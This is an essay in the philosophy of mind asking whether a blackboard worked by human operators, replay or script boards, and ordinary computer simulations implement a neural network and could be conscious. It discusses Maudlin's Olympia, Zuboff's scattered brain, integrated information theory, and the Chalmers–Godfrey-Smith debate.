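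Shiller says that the general case for integrity gives only weak support to any single constraint, and that he has found it hard to isolate most of the constraints in examples where his intuitions are strong. The Brain Transducer has this problem too, because it both replaces the material and acts on it from outside. We can't tell from the example alone whether rebuilding each brain from the same atoms would be enough.

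### A dilemma about laptops

In *Implementing artificial consciousness*, Dung and Kersten (2024) reply to a later version of Shiller's proposal, which keeps the constraints on material complexity, causal integration and continuity. They explain causal integration by contrasting a bomb with a book. A bomb's effects come from its internal chemistry, but a book's effects depend on how its readers respond.

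Their objection is a dilemma about what the constraints apply to. They agree with Shiller that conventional computers fail the constraints. So if the constraints are conditions on implementing any computation, a laptop computes nothing. But any theory of implementation has to count laptops as computing, just as it has to exclude stomachs.

The constraints could instead apply only to the computations behind consciousness. Dung and Kersten think this is ad hoc if the right computation may be all that consciousness requires, as their opponents allow. They compare it to saying that parts make up a house in one sense if they are wooden and in another if they are concrete. The constraints would also lose much of their support, because triviality arguments show that computation in general needs some restrictions but give no reason for special ones that apply only to consciousness.

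Dung and Kersten conclude that the constraints are probably false, although they think the intuitions behind them are partly right. On their preferred account of computation, the mechanistic one, a mechanism's components have to make a causal difference to what it does, but they don't have to do so by their own intrinsic powers. So a book and its readers can implement a computation, provided they work together in the same way as the parts of a more typical mechanism. The same should be true of a blackboard and its operators. Dung and Kersten argue that anyone who still feels certain that such a system has no mind should conclude that the right computation isn't enough for a mind.

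I think the laptop half of the dilemma is hard to rebut if the question is whether the board and its operators run the network. The other half is weaker, because a functionalist can hold that a mind depends on causal roles without accepting that it depends only on computation, and can say that a neuron's role includes acting directly on other parts. On this view, the board would run the network and still lack a mind. Dung and Kersten would classify this as rejecting computationalism, and they don't try to rule that out.

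Liu (2026), in the abstract of a conference talk, argues that the dilemma is too hasty. Strictly applied, the main theories of computation require objective physical processes to carry the computational structure. A machine may therefore implement simple digital operations without implementing the brain model that programmers say it runs. By analogy, the operators would implement a procedure of reading, looking up and writing, and the network might only be a description of the results. But this is harder to defend when every neuron has its own mark in a fixed place on the board.

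### Causal power over oneself

Integrated information theory, a well-known theory of consciousness, is stricter. It holds that a system is conscious only if it has causal power over itself as a single whole. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the theory in terms of what a physical system can do to itself, not in terms of computation. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025), which develops the theory's mathematics, gives two requirements. The system must provide itself with a range of alternative states, and it must specify one of them by making it more probable than the others. Without operators, a chalk mark at most keeps itself as it is. No mark makes any state of another mark more probable, so the marks don't form a whole.

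Adding the operators to the system doesn't help much, because of the theory's exclusion axiom. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), this axiom means that each element can belong to only one conscious system at a time. The operators' neurons already belong to the operators' own minds. Those neurons could belong to a mind that included the board only if the operators stopped being separate conscious beings, which is hard to believe of people who are only reading a blackboard and writing on it.

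This gives Putnam's clause the theoretical backing it lacked, but Block's spaceships are still a problem. If the crews' bodies count as elements of your brain, either you or the crews must lack a mind. Shiller also notes that the theory would make certain complex structures of logic gates conscious, although they show no sophisticated behaviour. People who find a conscious blackboard absurd may find this similarly absurd.

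### What makes a helper external

Shiller writes that neurons need no external force to manage them, but they do need help. Blood brings them oxygen, without which a person loses consciousness within seconds. At most synapses, the signal crosses the gap only because a chemical transmitter drifts across it. Glia, the other main cells of the nervous system, insulate nerve fibres and clear away used transmitter. If a neuron does its own work even with this help, the blackboard's operators must be external in some way that blood and glia are not.

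One suggestion is that blood only keeps neurons working, while the operators decide what happens next. This distinction roughly holds for blood but less well for glia, which clear away transmitter and so affect how strongly a neuron responds to the next signal.

Dung and Kersten mention a test for whether something is a component of a mechanism. We should be able to change what the whole does by interfering with the component, and change what the component does by interfering with the whole. The operators pass, because the network stops if we distract them, and they write different marks if we put the network into a different state. But blood also passes, since stopping it stops the brain, and a busy region of the brain draws more blood, which is what fMRI detects. The test therefore supports counting the operators as part of the system, but it doesn't distinguish components from things that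 only keep the system running.

The operators' agency doesn't seem to be what matters for causal integration, though it would matter for Putnam's clause. If a clockwork arm replaced the operators and did exactly what they do, the chalk would be just as passive. The operators have purposes and could refuse to work, but so could the crews of Block's spaceships, and Block thinks you would feel pain as before.

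Replaceability also fails as a test of what belongs to the system. A new team can take over the board at 011, which suggests that the operators are not part of it. But the operators replace the chalk marks at every step, so the test gives even more reason to exclude the marks.

Where the rule is stored looks more promising, because the rule distinguishes one network from another. In a brain, a neuron's rule lies largely in its own connections and in how easily it fires. On the three-neuron board, the rule lies in the operator's head. If she learned "next A = B or C" instead of "next A = B and C", the same chalk marks would belong to a different network.

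But we can move the rule onto the board. Beside each mark, we write a strength for each incoming connection and a threshold:

| Neuron | Connection strengths | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 from B, 1 from C | 2 |
| B | 1 from A, 1 from C | 1 |
| C | −1 from A | 0 |

The operator can now follow the same instruction for every neuron, which is to add up the strengths from the neurons that are on and write 1 if the total reaches the threshold. For A, the total reaches 2 only if B and C are both on. If we change A's threshold to 1, A follows "B or C", and the operator doesn't have to learn a new rule. A board the size of a brain would probably need numbers like these written on it anyway, since nobody could memorize them all. Most of the rule would then be on the board, but the chalk would be no more active than before, because a person would still have to do the adding that the cell membrane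 does in a neuron.

The result also depends on what we count as a part. Suppose we put one operator in each of three boxes, with one neuron's mark on the outside of each box. The operator in A's box watches the marks for B and C and changes only A's mark. If we count each box as a part, the parts change their own states in response to one another, so they satisfy causal integration, although Putnam's clause may exclude them because there are people inside. If we count only the marks as parts, they still don't satisfy causal integration. If relays replaced the people, the boxes would satisfy both causal integration and Putnam's clause.

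Suppose that one operator runs between the three boxes. While she is in A's box, the boxes for B and C can do nothing. This is a real difference in organization, so a functionalist has a principled reason to care about it, beyond a feeling that chalk can't think. It is harder to say why it should matter for a mind. In both systems, some failures would affect every part and others only some. All the neurons in a brain depend on one heart, and an operator who forgot the rule for C could still update A and B correctly.

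Asking the systems about their experiences wouldn't help. If we connected brain-sized versions to loudspeakers, the system with an operator in every box and the system with a single operator would give the same answers, although the second would take much longer.

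## Whether it matters what the marks would have done

When nobody alters a mark during a run, the copying and replay boards show exactly the same marks as the rule-following board. They fail the causal condition on implementation only because of what they would have shown if somebody had altered one. If nobody ever does, it is hard to see how this failure could determine whether a board has a mind.

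### Neurons on a schedule

In *The Story of a Brain* (1981), Arnold Zuboff describes a man whose body is rotting away. His scientist friends keep his brain alive in a bath and stimulate it so that the neurons fire as they would during pleasant experiences. Then a watchman accidentally splits the brain into its two halves. Wires or radio would carry signals between the halves slightly too slowly, so the friends fit each half with a cartridge that plays a prepared sequence of the impulses the other half would have sent. Each half now does what it would have done in a whole brain, although neither affects the other.

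One of the group, Cassander, worries that they have given up "actual causal connection", which might be essential to the experience. The others ask how the neurons could detect its absence. If somebody connected a mouth to the brain, it would report the experience as it always had.

Ten centuries later, billions of people each look after a single neuron in its own bath, and a cartridge fires each neuron on schedule. A man called Spoilar then reasons that any neuron can stand in for another of the same type. If so, one neuron of each type, firing once, would be enough for every possible experience, and the neurons in anybody's head already meet that condition. But then Spoilar's own experiences, including the ones that taught him about neurons, might come from scattered, unrelated firings. He concludes that physiology undermines itself unless Cassander was at least partly right.

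The scheduled neurons are in the same position as the marks on the replay board. In *The Mind's I*, Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter comment on what the story's cartridges would have to contain. They imagine a strike that closes every television station, and a company that posts out cartridges containing ten channels of invented news, sport and soap opera. Inventing this realistically would be so hard that, in practice, somebody would have to film the real world. Similarly, a script for a board depicting a network the size of a brain would have to come from a brain, or from a calculation much like one. So there may well have been a mind when somebody made the script, but it doesn't follow that there is another when somebody plays it back.

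In a footnote, Tim Maudlin gives the obvious functionalist reply to Zuboff. In the original brain, if neuron A had not fired, neuron B would not have fired either. Once the cartridges are in place, B fires whether or not A does, so the neurons no longer play their old roles. This suggests that the scattered brain falls short because it lacks these counterfactuals, but Maudlin's main argument is that counterfactuals can't make the difference.

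### Klara and Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, sets out three claims and argues that they can't all be true:

- Running the right program on the right data is enough for a conscious state, such as a toothache.
- Nothing can have that state unless it is performing some nontrivial computation.
- What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period, so adding an object that does nothing and affects nothing can't make a difference.

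Maudlin asks how little a machine can do while still running the program. He doesn't rely on a feeling that machines made of odd materials can't have experiences. For all he knows, water moving through pipes could have a toothache.

He begins with a machine called Klara, which runs the program by moving along a tape, reading and changing the symbols on it. The tape is a row of water troughs, with a full trough meaning 1 and an empty one 0. Suppose Klara has a toothache whenever it runs the program from one particular arrangement of full and empty troughs. Maudlin then describes a second machine, Olympia, designed to match that run.

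1. He puts the troughs in a line, in the order in which Klara visits them. If she visits a trough twice, he puts another trough at the later place and joins the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same symbol.
2. He sends an arm along the line. It fills and empties the troughs exactly as Klara did, but it follows a fixed sequence and doesn't respond to the water it finds.
3. He gives each trough a float. When the arm passes, the float stays still if the water is at the level Klara would have found, and moves if it isn't.
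4. He adds a copy of Klara for each step, with a block of wood jamming its gears in the state that Klara would have reached by then. If a float moves, it pulls a chain that removes the block. The arm stops, and that copy of Klara takes over.

After the second step, Olympia is like a replay board. Maudlin thinks that anyone who believes consciousness is a matter of computation should deny that the arm has a toothache, because it would do the same thing whatever the troughs contained. With the idle copies of Klara added, Olympia does what Klara would have done whatever anyone puts in the troughs, so on that view she is running the program and should have a toothache. But on the original run, no float moves and no gear turns, so Olympia's activity is the same as it would have been without the copies. The copies would then make the whole difference between a toothache and no toothache, even though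 they do nothing.

Much smaller changes have the same effect. Suppose somebody hangs a thin piece of metal between the frozen gears of each copy, without touching them. The gears would now jam if a block came out, so Olympia no longer has the right counterfactuals. Or suppose the chains rust until they would snap if a float pulled them. The run doesn't change at that point, yet the toothache would have to stop.

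Maudlin argues that a difference in counterfactuals need not be a difference in physical activity. If we remove a few pins from a pinball machine, and the ball never comes near them, it follows the same path for the same reasons, although some other shots would now go differently. He also considers two perfect recordings of a brain, made before and after someone cut a connection that played no part in the activity recorded either time. Every neuron fires at the same times in both. Anyone who thinks that counterfactuals matter would have to wonder whether the person was conscious only the first time.

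Maudlin rejects Searle's Chinese room argument but reaches the same conclusion, that running a program isn't enough for a mind. He leaves open that brains made of silicon or water pipes could be conscious, because their parts would really act on one another.

### Deleting the unused branches

Bishop gets a similar result by deleting parts of a robot's program. His first robot has the same fine-grained organization as a conscious being, and it keeps reporting that it sees red as it looks at an unchanging red square. His second robot goes through the same states in a fixed sequence. If counterfactuals matter, the first robot sees red and the second sees nothing.

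Bishop gradually turns the first robot into the second by deleting, one at a time, the branches that its program doesn't take. As in the fading qualia argument, we can ask what happens to the robot's experience along the way. If it fades, the cause is the loss of code that the robot was never going to run. Bishop finds this so implausible that he concludes the two robots must have the same experience. But Putnam's method can match almost any physical object to a single fixed series of states, so functionalism would then imply that almost everything has experiences.

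*Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, the abstract of a talk, presents Bishop's argument as a dilemma. If computation doesn't require strong causal connections, it depends too much on the observer to explain consciousness. If it does require them, the explanation has to mention states that never occur.

Chalmers replies that the fading qualia argument doesn't work for Bishop's deletions. In the original argument, Joe's beliefs stayed the same while his experience faded, so he ended up badly wrong about his own mind. Bishop's deletions plausibly destroy the beliefs too, because a robot that would say "red" whatever we showed it hardly believes that the square is red. If so, the robot isn't mistaken about its experience the way Joe was.

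Bishop had tried to block this reply by imagining a fault in the first robot's camera that leaves the stored image permanently red. The robot can no longer respond to real colours, but its program still runs normally on the same data, so its experience should be the same. Chalmers compares this robot to a blind person, whose thoughts could still go in many directions, unlike those of a clockwork robot. He adds that it is hard to see how any physical property gives rise to consciousness, so it is not much harder to suppose that dispositions are among the properties that do.

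Chalmers's reply is convincing about beliefs, since believing something is partly a matter of what you would say and do in other situations. It is less convincing about a toothache, which seems to happen entirely at a particular time. The reply also doesn't answer Maudlin, whose argument doesn't depend on whether anybody would be mistaken.

But Bishop's deletions don't produce a script. Suppose an operator at the three-neuron board uses the eight-line table instead of the rule. A run from 010 never reaches 000, 100 or 101, so we cross out those three lines. She still has to look at the board, find 010 in the table and write 001. To turn this into the replay version, we also have to stop her looking at the board, which she actually did at every step. So a functionalist can accept all of Bishop's deletions and still object to the script.

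### Fragile glasses and a bomb

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, describes a mismatch between consciousness, which depends on activity, and computation, which seems to depend on structure, including structure that stays idle. Klein's solution is to explain implementation in terms of dispositions. On this account, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing, so the idle structure isn't needed.

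This is possible because a disposition isn't the same as a counterfactual. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if you dropped it. A steel cup isn't fragile just because somebody is standing by to crush it if it falls. Olympia's arm is like the steel cup, since the right things would happen only because something else would intervene.

Shiller's case is more like the glass in foam. *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* describes an ordinary person near a bomb that, by luck, never goes off. While the bomb is there, most departures from the brain's actual activity would probably end with the bomb vaporising the brain. The usual counterfactuals about the brain are therefore false, but it is natural to think that the person is conscious. If the neurons' dispositions are what matter, we can explain why, because the bomb doesn't change them.

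At the blackboard, an operator who knows the rule is disposed to write 001 when she sees 010. She exercises that disposition when she follows the rule, but not when she works from a script, though she still has it. Dispositions therefore help to exclude the replay board only if we count just the ones exercised during the run. A supporter of this approach also has to say which material does the computing. If we include everything in Olympia, the idle copies of Klara are part of the machine, and their dispositions are part of Olympia's.

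### Playing a brain back to itself

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), Gidon, Aru and Larkum turn Zuboff's story into an experiment that neuroscientists might one day attempt. They imagine recording every firing of every neuron in a woman's brain while she looks at a green light and presses a button to report seeing it. They then imagine three changes and ask after each whether she would still see green.

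1. They play the recording back into the same neurons. Each neuron has a voltage clamp, a device that injects whatever current is needed to keep the neuron at a chosen voltage. The clamps override the signals from other neurons, and they also drive the neurons that make her press the button.
2. They use light to block all the connections between the neurons, and play the recording again.
3. They cut out the visual cortex and play the recording into both parts of the brain.

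The clamps override all the signals between neurons in the first step, so the later steps don't change when any neuron fires. Anyone who thinks the woman sees green during the first replay will find it hard to deny that Zuboff's scattered brain does too. Denying that she sees green means accepting that the same firings can occur with or without the experience.

Nobody has done this experiment. Researchers have recorded a nerve impulse at a giant synapse in a squid and replayed it there, and the next cell responded almost exactly as it had to the original. But the largest electrode system that Gidon and colleagues mention has 65,536 channels, and a human brain has more than a million times as many neurons.

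Gidon and colleagues find that several theories of consciousness give no reason for the experience to stop. One of these theories links consciousness to feedback between areas of the cortex, but a replay can reproduce all the firing the feedback would have caused. Theories based on the brain's electromagnetic field could imply that the experience changes when the surgeons remove the visual cortex. Integrated information theory implies that it stops at the first replay, when the neurons no longer affect one another.

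Gidon and colleagues ask why a brain should need these internal effects when a heart doesn't. If we replayed the activity of every heart cell, the heart would still pump blood, even though its cells no longer triggered one another. The replayed brain likewise still presses the button, which is its equivalent of pumping. A functionalist can answer that pumping is something a heart does to blood, while a mental state depends partly on what other mental states it causes.

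In their sequel, *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) actually carried out a replay, using a simulation. They had the "brain" of an artificial subject perform a simple computation, recorded each neuron while the subject received a visual stimulus, and played the recordings back into the same neurons. This ruled out all the other patterns of activity that might have occurred, and so degraded the computation. They also found a special case in which the replay ruled out the alternatives without affecting the ongoing activity, which developed naturally in response to the stimulus.

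A voltage clamp shows how this could happen. It supplies current only when a neuron departs from the recording. If the same stimulus makes the neurons fire as they did before, the clamp supplies no current, but it would have corrected any neuron that did something else.

Gidon and colleagues conclude that neural activity can stay the same while computational structure changes, which challenges the view that consciousness arises from computation in either machines or brains. Their simulation shows that this is possible, but it can't show what happens to experience, since it measures only the activity of simulated neurons. To draw a conclusion about experience, we still need Maudlin's assumption that experience can't change if the activity stays the same.

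### A sleeping colleague and a proofreader

We can set up both puzzles with three neurons. Suppose an operator copies 010, 001 and 011 from a script and never looks at the board. A colleague who knows the rule is asleep beside her. If the marks differ from the script, an alarm will wake him, and he will take over and apply the rule. Maudlin needed a copy of Klara for every step because part of her state was in her gears. Here one colleague is enough, because the whole state is on the board.

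If somebody changes 010 to 110, the alarm rings and the colleague writes 010, as the rule requires. So this board passes the alteration test, and all eight conditionals are true of it. Mallah could dismiss the claim that Bob would have come by and set the switches, since Bob wasn't coming, but this colleague is already in the room.

But nobody changes anything, and the colleague sleeps through the whole run. Before the next run, he forgets the rule. The operator copies out the same three lines, and the alarm checks the same marks and stays silent. The board now has the wrong counterfactuals, because if the colleague woke up, he wouldn't know what to write. The two runs differ only in whether he remembers the rule while he sleeps. If a mind needs the right counterfactuals, a brain-sized version of the board could have a mind in the first run but not in the second.

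For the 2025 case, the operators follow the rule while a proofreader checks the board against a script. If a mark departs from the script, she corrects it before the operators read it. On an undisturbed run, she changes nothing. The operators read 010 and write 001, then read 001 and write 011. If somebody changed 010 to 110, she would change it back, and the operators would still write 001.

| Board | Source of the next marks | Next marks after a change from 010 to 110 | Do the marks help to produce the next ones on an undisturbed run? |
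|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-following | Rule | 010 | Yes |
| Rule-following with a proofreader | Rule | 001 | Yes |
| Replay with a sleeping colleague | Script | 010 | No |
| Replay | Script | 001 | No |

The alteration test gives the wrong answer about causes when a helper is waiting to step in. To find out whether the present marks produce the next ones, we also have to check where the operators get their information during the run.

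### Four possible answers

One answer is that following a script is enough to implement the network. All four boards in the table would then have the same claim to a mind, and the sleeping colleague and the proofreader would make no difference. A brain-sized copying board would also have a claim, so the room might contain a second mind besides the brain's. But the script already contains the right marks in the right order, so it isn't clear what copying them onto a board would add. Anyone who accepts the board but not the script, or Putnam's wall, needs some reason for treating the board differently.

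Someone who requires the right counterfactuals can exclude the ordinary replay and copying boards, but must then accept that whether a board implements the network can depend on the sleeping colleague's memory. It can also depend on the proofreader, unless we ignore interference from outside the system, and then we need a rule for deciding what is outside.

Bishop recommends giving up the computational account. Doing so removes the question of which board runs the right program, but unused possibilities may still matter. Integrated information theory, which isn't a computational theory, measures consciousness by all the ways a system's parts could affect one another, including ways they never do.

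The remaining answer is to require actual causal links, so that each state of the network helps to produce the next. Maudlin thinks a theory of mind must include both these links and counterfactuals. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) makes the links part of computation. According to this paper, Olympia isn't computing, because her input is not an active cause of what she does. A computational theory of consciousness could therefore still be true. Hardcastle also defends such theories in *Conscious Computations*, arguing that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. We could say that Olympia runs the program without having a mind or that she doesn't run it at all, but in either case the idle copies of Klara can't give her a toothache.

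This requirement excludes the copying, log and replay boards because during the run the marks already on the board have no effect on the next ones. What the sleeping colleague remembers doesn't change this. The rule-following board meets the requirement with or without the proofreader, provided that a causal link through a person counts.

### The trouble with silence

Requiring actual links also creates problems. It implies that the woman in the 2022 experiment stops seeing green as soon as the replay begins, although every neuron fires as before and she still presses the button. Gidon and colleagues point out a practical consequence for blind people who see using electrodes in the visual cortex. Adding electrodes might at first improve their vision, but adding more beyond some number could make their experience poorer, because the electrodes would prevent too many neurons from affecting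 one another.

We also don't know how many links a mind can lose. If an operator copies C's marks from a script but works out A and B by the rule, four of the network's five influences remain. In a brain-sized network, we could replace the links one at a time, and no particular number of replacements looks like the point at which the mind would disappear.

A more basic problem is that neurons affect one another by staying silent as well as by firing. The rule for C is "next C = not A". In living tissue, C might fire by itself unless A sent a signal to stop it. In states 010, 001 and 011, A is off and sends no signal, so C comes on at the next step. If only signals count as causal links, there is no link from A to C during this run. If A's silence also counts, we have to say how it differs from the silence of a neuron that isn't connected to C. While A is off, cutting its connection to C would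 change only what would have happened if A had fired, which is a counterfactual.

Maudlin suggests that the activity in the system must directly support the counterfactuals. That requirement excludes the sleeping colleague, who takes no part in writing the marks. It is less clear whether it also excludes an intact connection that carries no signal. A functionalist could say that the connection counts because it belongs to neurons that are active in the run, but then an idle structure would be making a difference.

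The rule-following board doesn't have this problem, because a 0 is a chalk mark, just as a 1 is. The operator has to see the 0 at A before she writes a 1 at C, so there is a causal link where the living network might have only a neuron that isn't firing. If a mind needed as many of these links as possible, the blackboard would be a better candidate than the brain.

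## Whether a computer simulation is in the same position as the board

An ordinary computer, like the room with the blackboard, keeps its data in one place and changes it from another. *Neuromorphic Computing* (2025) traces this layout to the mathematician John von Neumann's work during the Second World War. A memory stores both the data and the instructions, a processor calculates, and a channel called a bus carries information between them. If such a machine simulates a brain, each neuron's state is a value in memory, and the processor reads the values and writes new ones. Like chalk marks, the values do nothing by themselves, so anyone who denies that a board updated by people following rules implements the network may have to deny that the simulation does.

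A computer can also do the jobs of the other boards. It is like the copying board when it displays signals from electrodes in a living brain, and like the replay board when it plays back a file of old recordings. The screen of any simulation is like the log board, because it only shows results already in memory. The relevant comparison is between the rule-following board and the memory of a computer that calculates each state of a network from the previous one.

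### One update in memory

Suppose a computer runs the three-neuron network and has reached the state 010. It uses six memory cells, three for the present state and three for the next one. The extra cells prevent the mistake the lone operator made earlier, when she updated C from A's new mark.

| Stage | Computer | Rule-following board |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rule for A | The processor fetches an instruction from memory | The operator remembers the rule or looks it up |
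| Read the values | The bus carries B's 1 and C's 0 to the processor | She looks at B's 1 and C's 0 |
| Apply the rule | A circuit combines them and gives 0 | She works out that A should be off |
| Store the result | The processor writes 0 in the cell for A's next value | She writes 0 in a spare space for A |
| Do the same for B and C | B gets 0 and C gets 1 | B gets 0 and C gets 1 |
| Change over | The program uses the new cells, 001, as the present state | She wipes off the old marks and puts 001 in their place |

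If somebody had changed A's cell from 0 to 1 just before this update, the result would have been 010, as on the board. So the computer passes the alteration test for the same reason the board does. The processor reads five values during the update, one for each influence among the neurons. Each influence is an ordinary chain of physical causes. For example, the charge in B's cell affects a voltage on the bus, which affects circuits in the processor, whose output sets the charge in A's new cell. On the board, the chain runs from B's mark through the operator's eyes, brain and hand to A's mark.

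The most obvious difference is that the board's operator has a mind and the computer's processor presumably doesn't. Someone who rejects the board because of Putnam's clause excluding systems whose parts have minds of their own can therefore accept the computer. The computer is also much faster, which matters if a mind has to keep up with its surroundings. Neither difference helps the computer if the problem with the board is that its data are passive.

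### Where the connections are

In the three-neuron network, A affects C but B doesn't. In a brain, there would probably be a connection from A to C and none from B to C. But in the computer's memory, the cells for A and B are wired to C's cell in the same way, only through the bus and the processor. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* argues that in simulated networks generally, the capacitors that store the states of two connected neurons are in no closer causal contact than those of two unconnected ones.

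To explain what is missing, the paper uses a simple model of a forest fire, in which a tree catches fire if a neighbouring tree is burning. Some students put candles on a chessboard to stand for trees, then light and remove them as the model's rules require. The flames are real, but they spread only because the students spread them. If the students instead use matches, arranged so that each one can light its neighbours, they only have to light the first. On the paper's account, the candles simulate a forest fire, while the matches duplicate one, because heat spreads the flames as it does in a forest. The operators and the processor both do what the students do with the candles, making each change that the rules require.

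A functionalist can answer that the computer does have a connection from A to C, namely the instruction to read A when updating C. The instruction is physical, and deleting it would end A's influence on C, just as cutting a nerve fibre would. But the instruction is as passive as the data, because the processor has to fetch it, just as the operator had to read the connection strengths when we wrote them beside the marks. The answer shows that the influence is real, but it will not satisfy someone who wants the neurons' stand-ins to act on each other directly.

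*From cacophony to hierarchy* draws the stronger conclusion that the causal structure of the machine is "fundamentally different" from that of the algorithm it runs, because everything has to pass through the same bottleneck. Integrated information theory leads to a similar conclusion. Campero and colleagues report that Chalmers asked publicly why, under the theory, standard computers are not conscious even though they can implement abstract machines that have some consciousness. They answer that the cause of every change still passes through components such as the serial processor, so integration is low at whatever level we describe the system.

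Schwitzgebel (2026) explains in *AI and Consciousness* that engineers deliberately build computers from separable components that pass each other finished results. The theory therefore implies that a computer would contain many small pockets of slight consciousness but no humanlike mind. It implies much the same about the blackboard room, except that the separate pockets there are the operators, who have full human minds.

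### Shiller's seven features

Nearly all the strange machines Shiller invented, including the yearly brain atlas, resemble something computers really do. Shiller then lists seven features of present hardware and software that might stop a simulated brain from properly implementing the brain's organization, even if the program is right. The last column of the table applies each feature to the rule-following board.

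| Feature | Shiller's reason | The rule-following board |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of contrast | Memory cells all look alike, and nothing in the data shows what it is for or where it begins and ends | Similar, though each neuron's mark has its own place |
| Material complexity | A network's values may be scattered around memory, so finding its state means tracing pointers and program logic | Better, since a 1 at A means that A is firing |
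| Lack of causal integration | Values sit in memory until the processor loads, changes and stores them | The same |
| Discontinuity | The machine assigns memory and processors as they become free, so different material may stand for the same neuron at different times | Better, since A's mark stays in A's place, though the chalk changes |
| Fragility | Changing one bit of a program can wreck it, whereas one stray firing rarely matters to a brain | Probably better, since one slip of the chalk changes one mark |
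| Disorder | Some bits of a number count for more than others, and formats vary, so similar levels of activity may not look similar | Better, if the marks are only 0s and 1s |
| Detachment | If each layer of a network goes to whichever processor is free, nothing settles in advance which one will handle the next layer | Depends on whether the operators have fixed posts |

Shiller explains material complexity by comparing a brain to an army and a computer to a multinational company. A satellite photograph shows roughly what an army is doing, as a scan does for a brain. But to find out what a company owns or owes, you need its paperwork. Similarly, you would learn very little from an X-ray of a computer unless you also traced how its programs use each piece of data.

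The six-cell program already shows mild discontinuity. A's value is in one cell at the first step, in another at the second, and back in the first cell at the third step. An operating system may also move the whole program elsewhere between runs.

If all seven features count, the computer is in a worse position than the board. Like the computer, the board clearly lacks causal integration, but it does better on most of the other features, because anyone can point to the place where A's state is. This is an odd result for a list of reasons to doubt computers. It arises partly because a real program has to share a machine with other programs, while the blackboard we imagined has only one job. A computer with only one job could do better too, and Shiller suggests reserving fixed regions of memory for a network so that the same cells always hold the same values.

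He also describes how engineers could make a simulation worse in these respects. They could encrypt the values of its neurons, so that similar levels of activity no longer looked alike. He suggests that encrypting only the parts of a simulated brain that process pain might make it less likely to feel pain without changing its behaviour. The blackboard's operators could do the same by writing some of the marks in cipher and decoding them before applying the rule. It is hard to believe that this would relieve any pain, since every mark would still depend on the same earlier marks. If it would not, disorder gives little reason to doubt that a computer simulation could feel pain, and the case against it depends more on features like causal integration.

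### Writing down a rhythm

A different objection, about what a value in memory can be, is based on the large-scale electrical rhythms that may matter to experience along with the signals between cells. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, draws this idea from the work of fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen. In these rhythms, charged particles move back and forth across cell membranes without making the cells fire. The rhythms make firing more or less likely, and firing changes the rhythms. A neuron can also contribute to the activity of different groups, depending on exactly when it fires. Godfrey-Smith admits that the details may be wrong but says he would bet on this picture.

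A programmer could include the rhythms in a simulation by dividing the brain into small regions and storing a voltage for each. Godfrey-Smith replies that quickly writing values to "a bunch of memory addresses that form a coordinate system" would only represent the rhythms. The machine would need some version of the process itself, with the right kind of relations between its parts, to realize them. Harnad (2012) had similarly objected to Chalmers that a computer can simulate the causal structure of a furnace or of thinking but can't implement either.

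The simulation computes each voltage from earlier ones, so unlike the copying board, it is more than a record. Godfrey-Smith objects that such relations between stored values only map onto the relations in a brain.

An example shows what he might mean. Suppose the voltage in one region rises from 6 to 7 to 8, then falls back to 7 and 6. The computer stores these values in binary, and we can count a charged memory cell as a 1.

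| Simulated voltage | Stored as | Charged cells |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0110 | 2 |
| 7 | 0111 | 3 |
| 8 | 1000 | 1 |
| 7 | 0111 | 3 |
| 6 | 0110 | 2 |

These cells hold the least charge when the simulated voltage is highest. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* uses this kind of mismatch to argue that digital simulations don't duplicate even the brain's computations. On its account, a duplicate needs some measurable quantity that rises and falls in proportion to the activity it stands for. The blackboard also lacks such a quantity, since a chalk 8 isn't bigger than a chalk 7. But the objection doesn't apply to the three-neuron network, where each neuron is only on or off and one charged cell can stand for "on".

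The paper considers the reply that the stored number is a high-level property of the machine, as temperature is of a gas. It answers that we can measure a temperature without adopting any code, whereas the same bits stand for different numbers under different codes. This answer is less convincing once the machine is running, because its circuits for adding and comparing treat 1000 as the next number after 0111, whether or not anybody interprets the bits. So something in the machine does rise and fall, but we can identify it only from how the circuits use the patterns.

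### The exchange over *Reality+*

Godfrey-Smith was responding to *Reality+*, a book in which Chalmers argues that we might be living in a computer simulation. The book's case for conscious simulations starts from a perfect simulation of a human brain.

Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that a computer simulation contains "genuine dynamics", because parts of the computer affect other parts in real patterns of oscillation. He thinks these dynamics replicate the structure of the activity among neurons, "at least at a certain level of abstraction", rather than merely representing it. In the three-neuron program, the charge in B's cell helps determine the charge in A's next cell. Voltages in the machine carry that influence, as electrical and chemical signals do in a brain.

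The same argument applies to the rule-following board, where B's mark helps determine A's. Chalmers regarded the demon that rewrote slips of paper in a skull as only a go-between, and the processor does the same job for memory cells. On his view, the computer and the board both implement the network. Neither does if the physical movement of charge through tissue matters, as Godfrey-Smith suspects. Chalmers says the real disagreement is about which level of abstraction matters for consciousness, and the blackboard example can't settle that, because both sides agree about what happens to the marks.

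They also disagree about how exact a simulation has to be. Godfrey-Smith had objected to the idea of a perfect copy, partly because of small differences in timing. Chalmers answers that a simulation only has to be humanlike, meaning that it simulates a way some human being might have been. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2024) replies that he never thought the simulation hypothesis required perfect copies. He was objecting to how *Reality+* uses them, for example in the claim that a perfect simulation of Chalmers "will behave exactly like me". He wanted to show that some common reasons for thinking minds could exist in other materials are bad.

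The written reply discusses five passages from Chalmers, but not the one about genuine dynamics. Godfrey-Smith could answer that passage by repeating that a simulation needs the right kind of relations between its parts, and that real causes can still be of the wrong kind. He would then have to say what makes them wrong. A different design could solve the problem if they are wrong because they pass through a processor, but it might not be enough if they are wrong because memory cells lack the brain's physical rhythms.

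Neither philosopher is certain. Godfrey-Smith puts the probability that conscious humanlike simulations are possible, in a broad sense, at 10 per cent. Chalmers prefers functionalism but treats biological views as serious possibilities. He suspects that we will be able to replace neurons one at a time without large changes in behaviour, perhaps within decades, and that doing so would give us evidence on the question.

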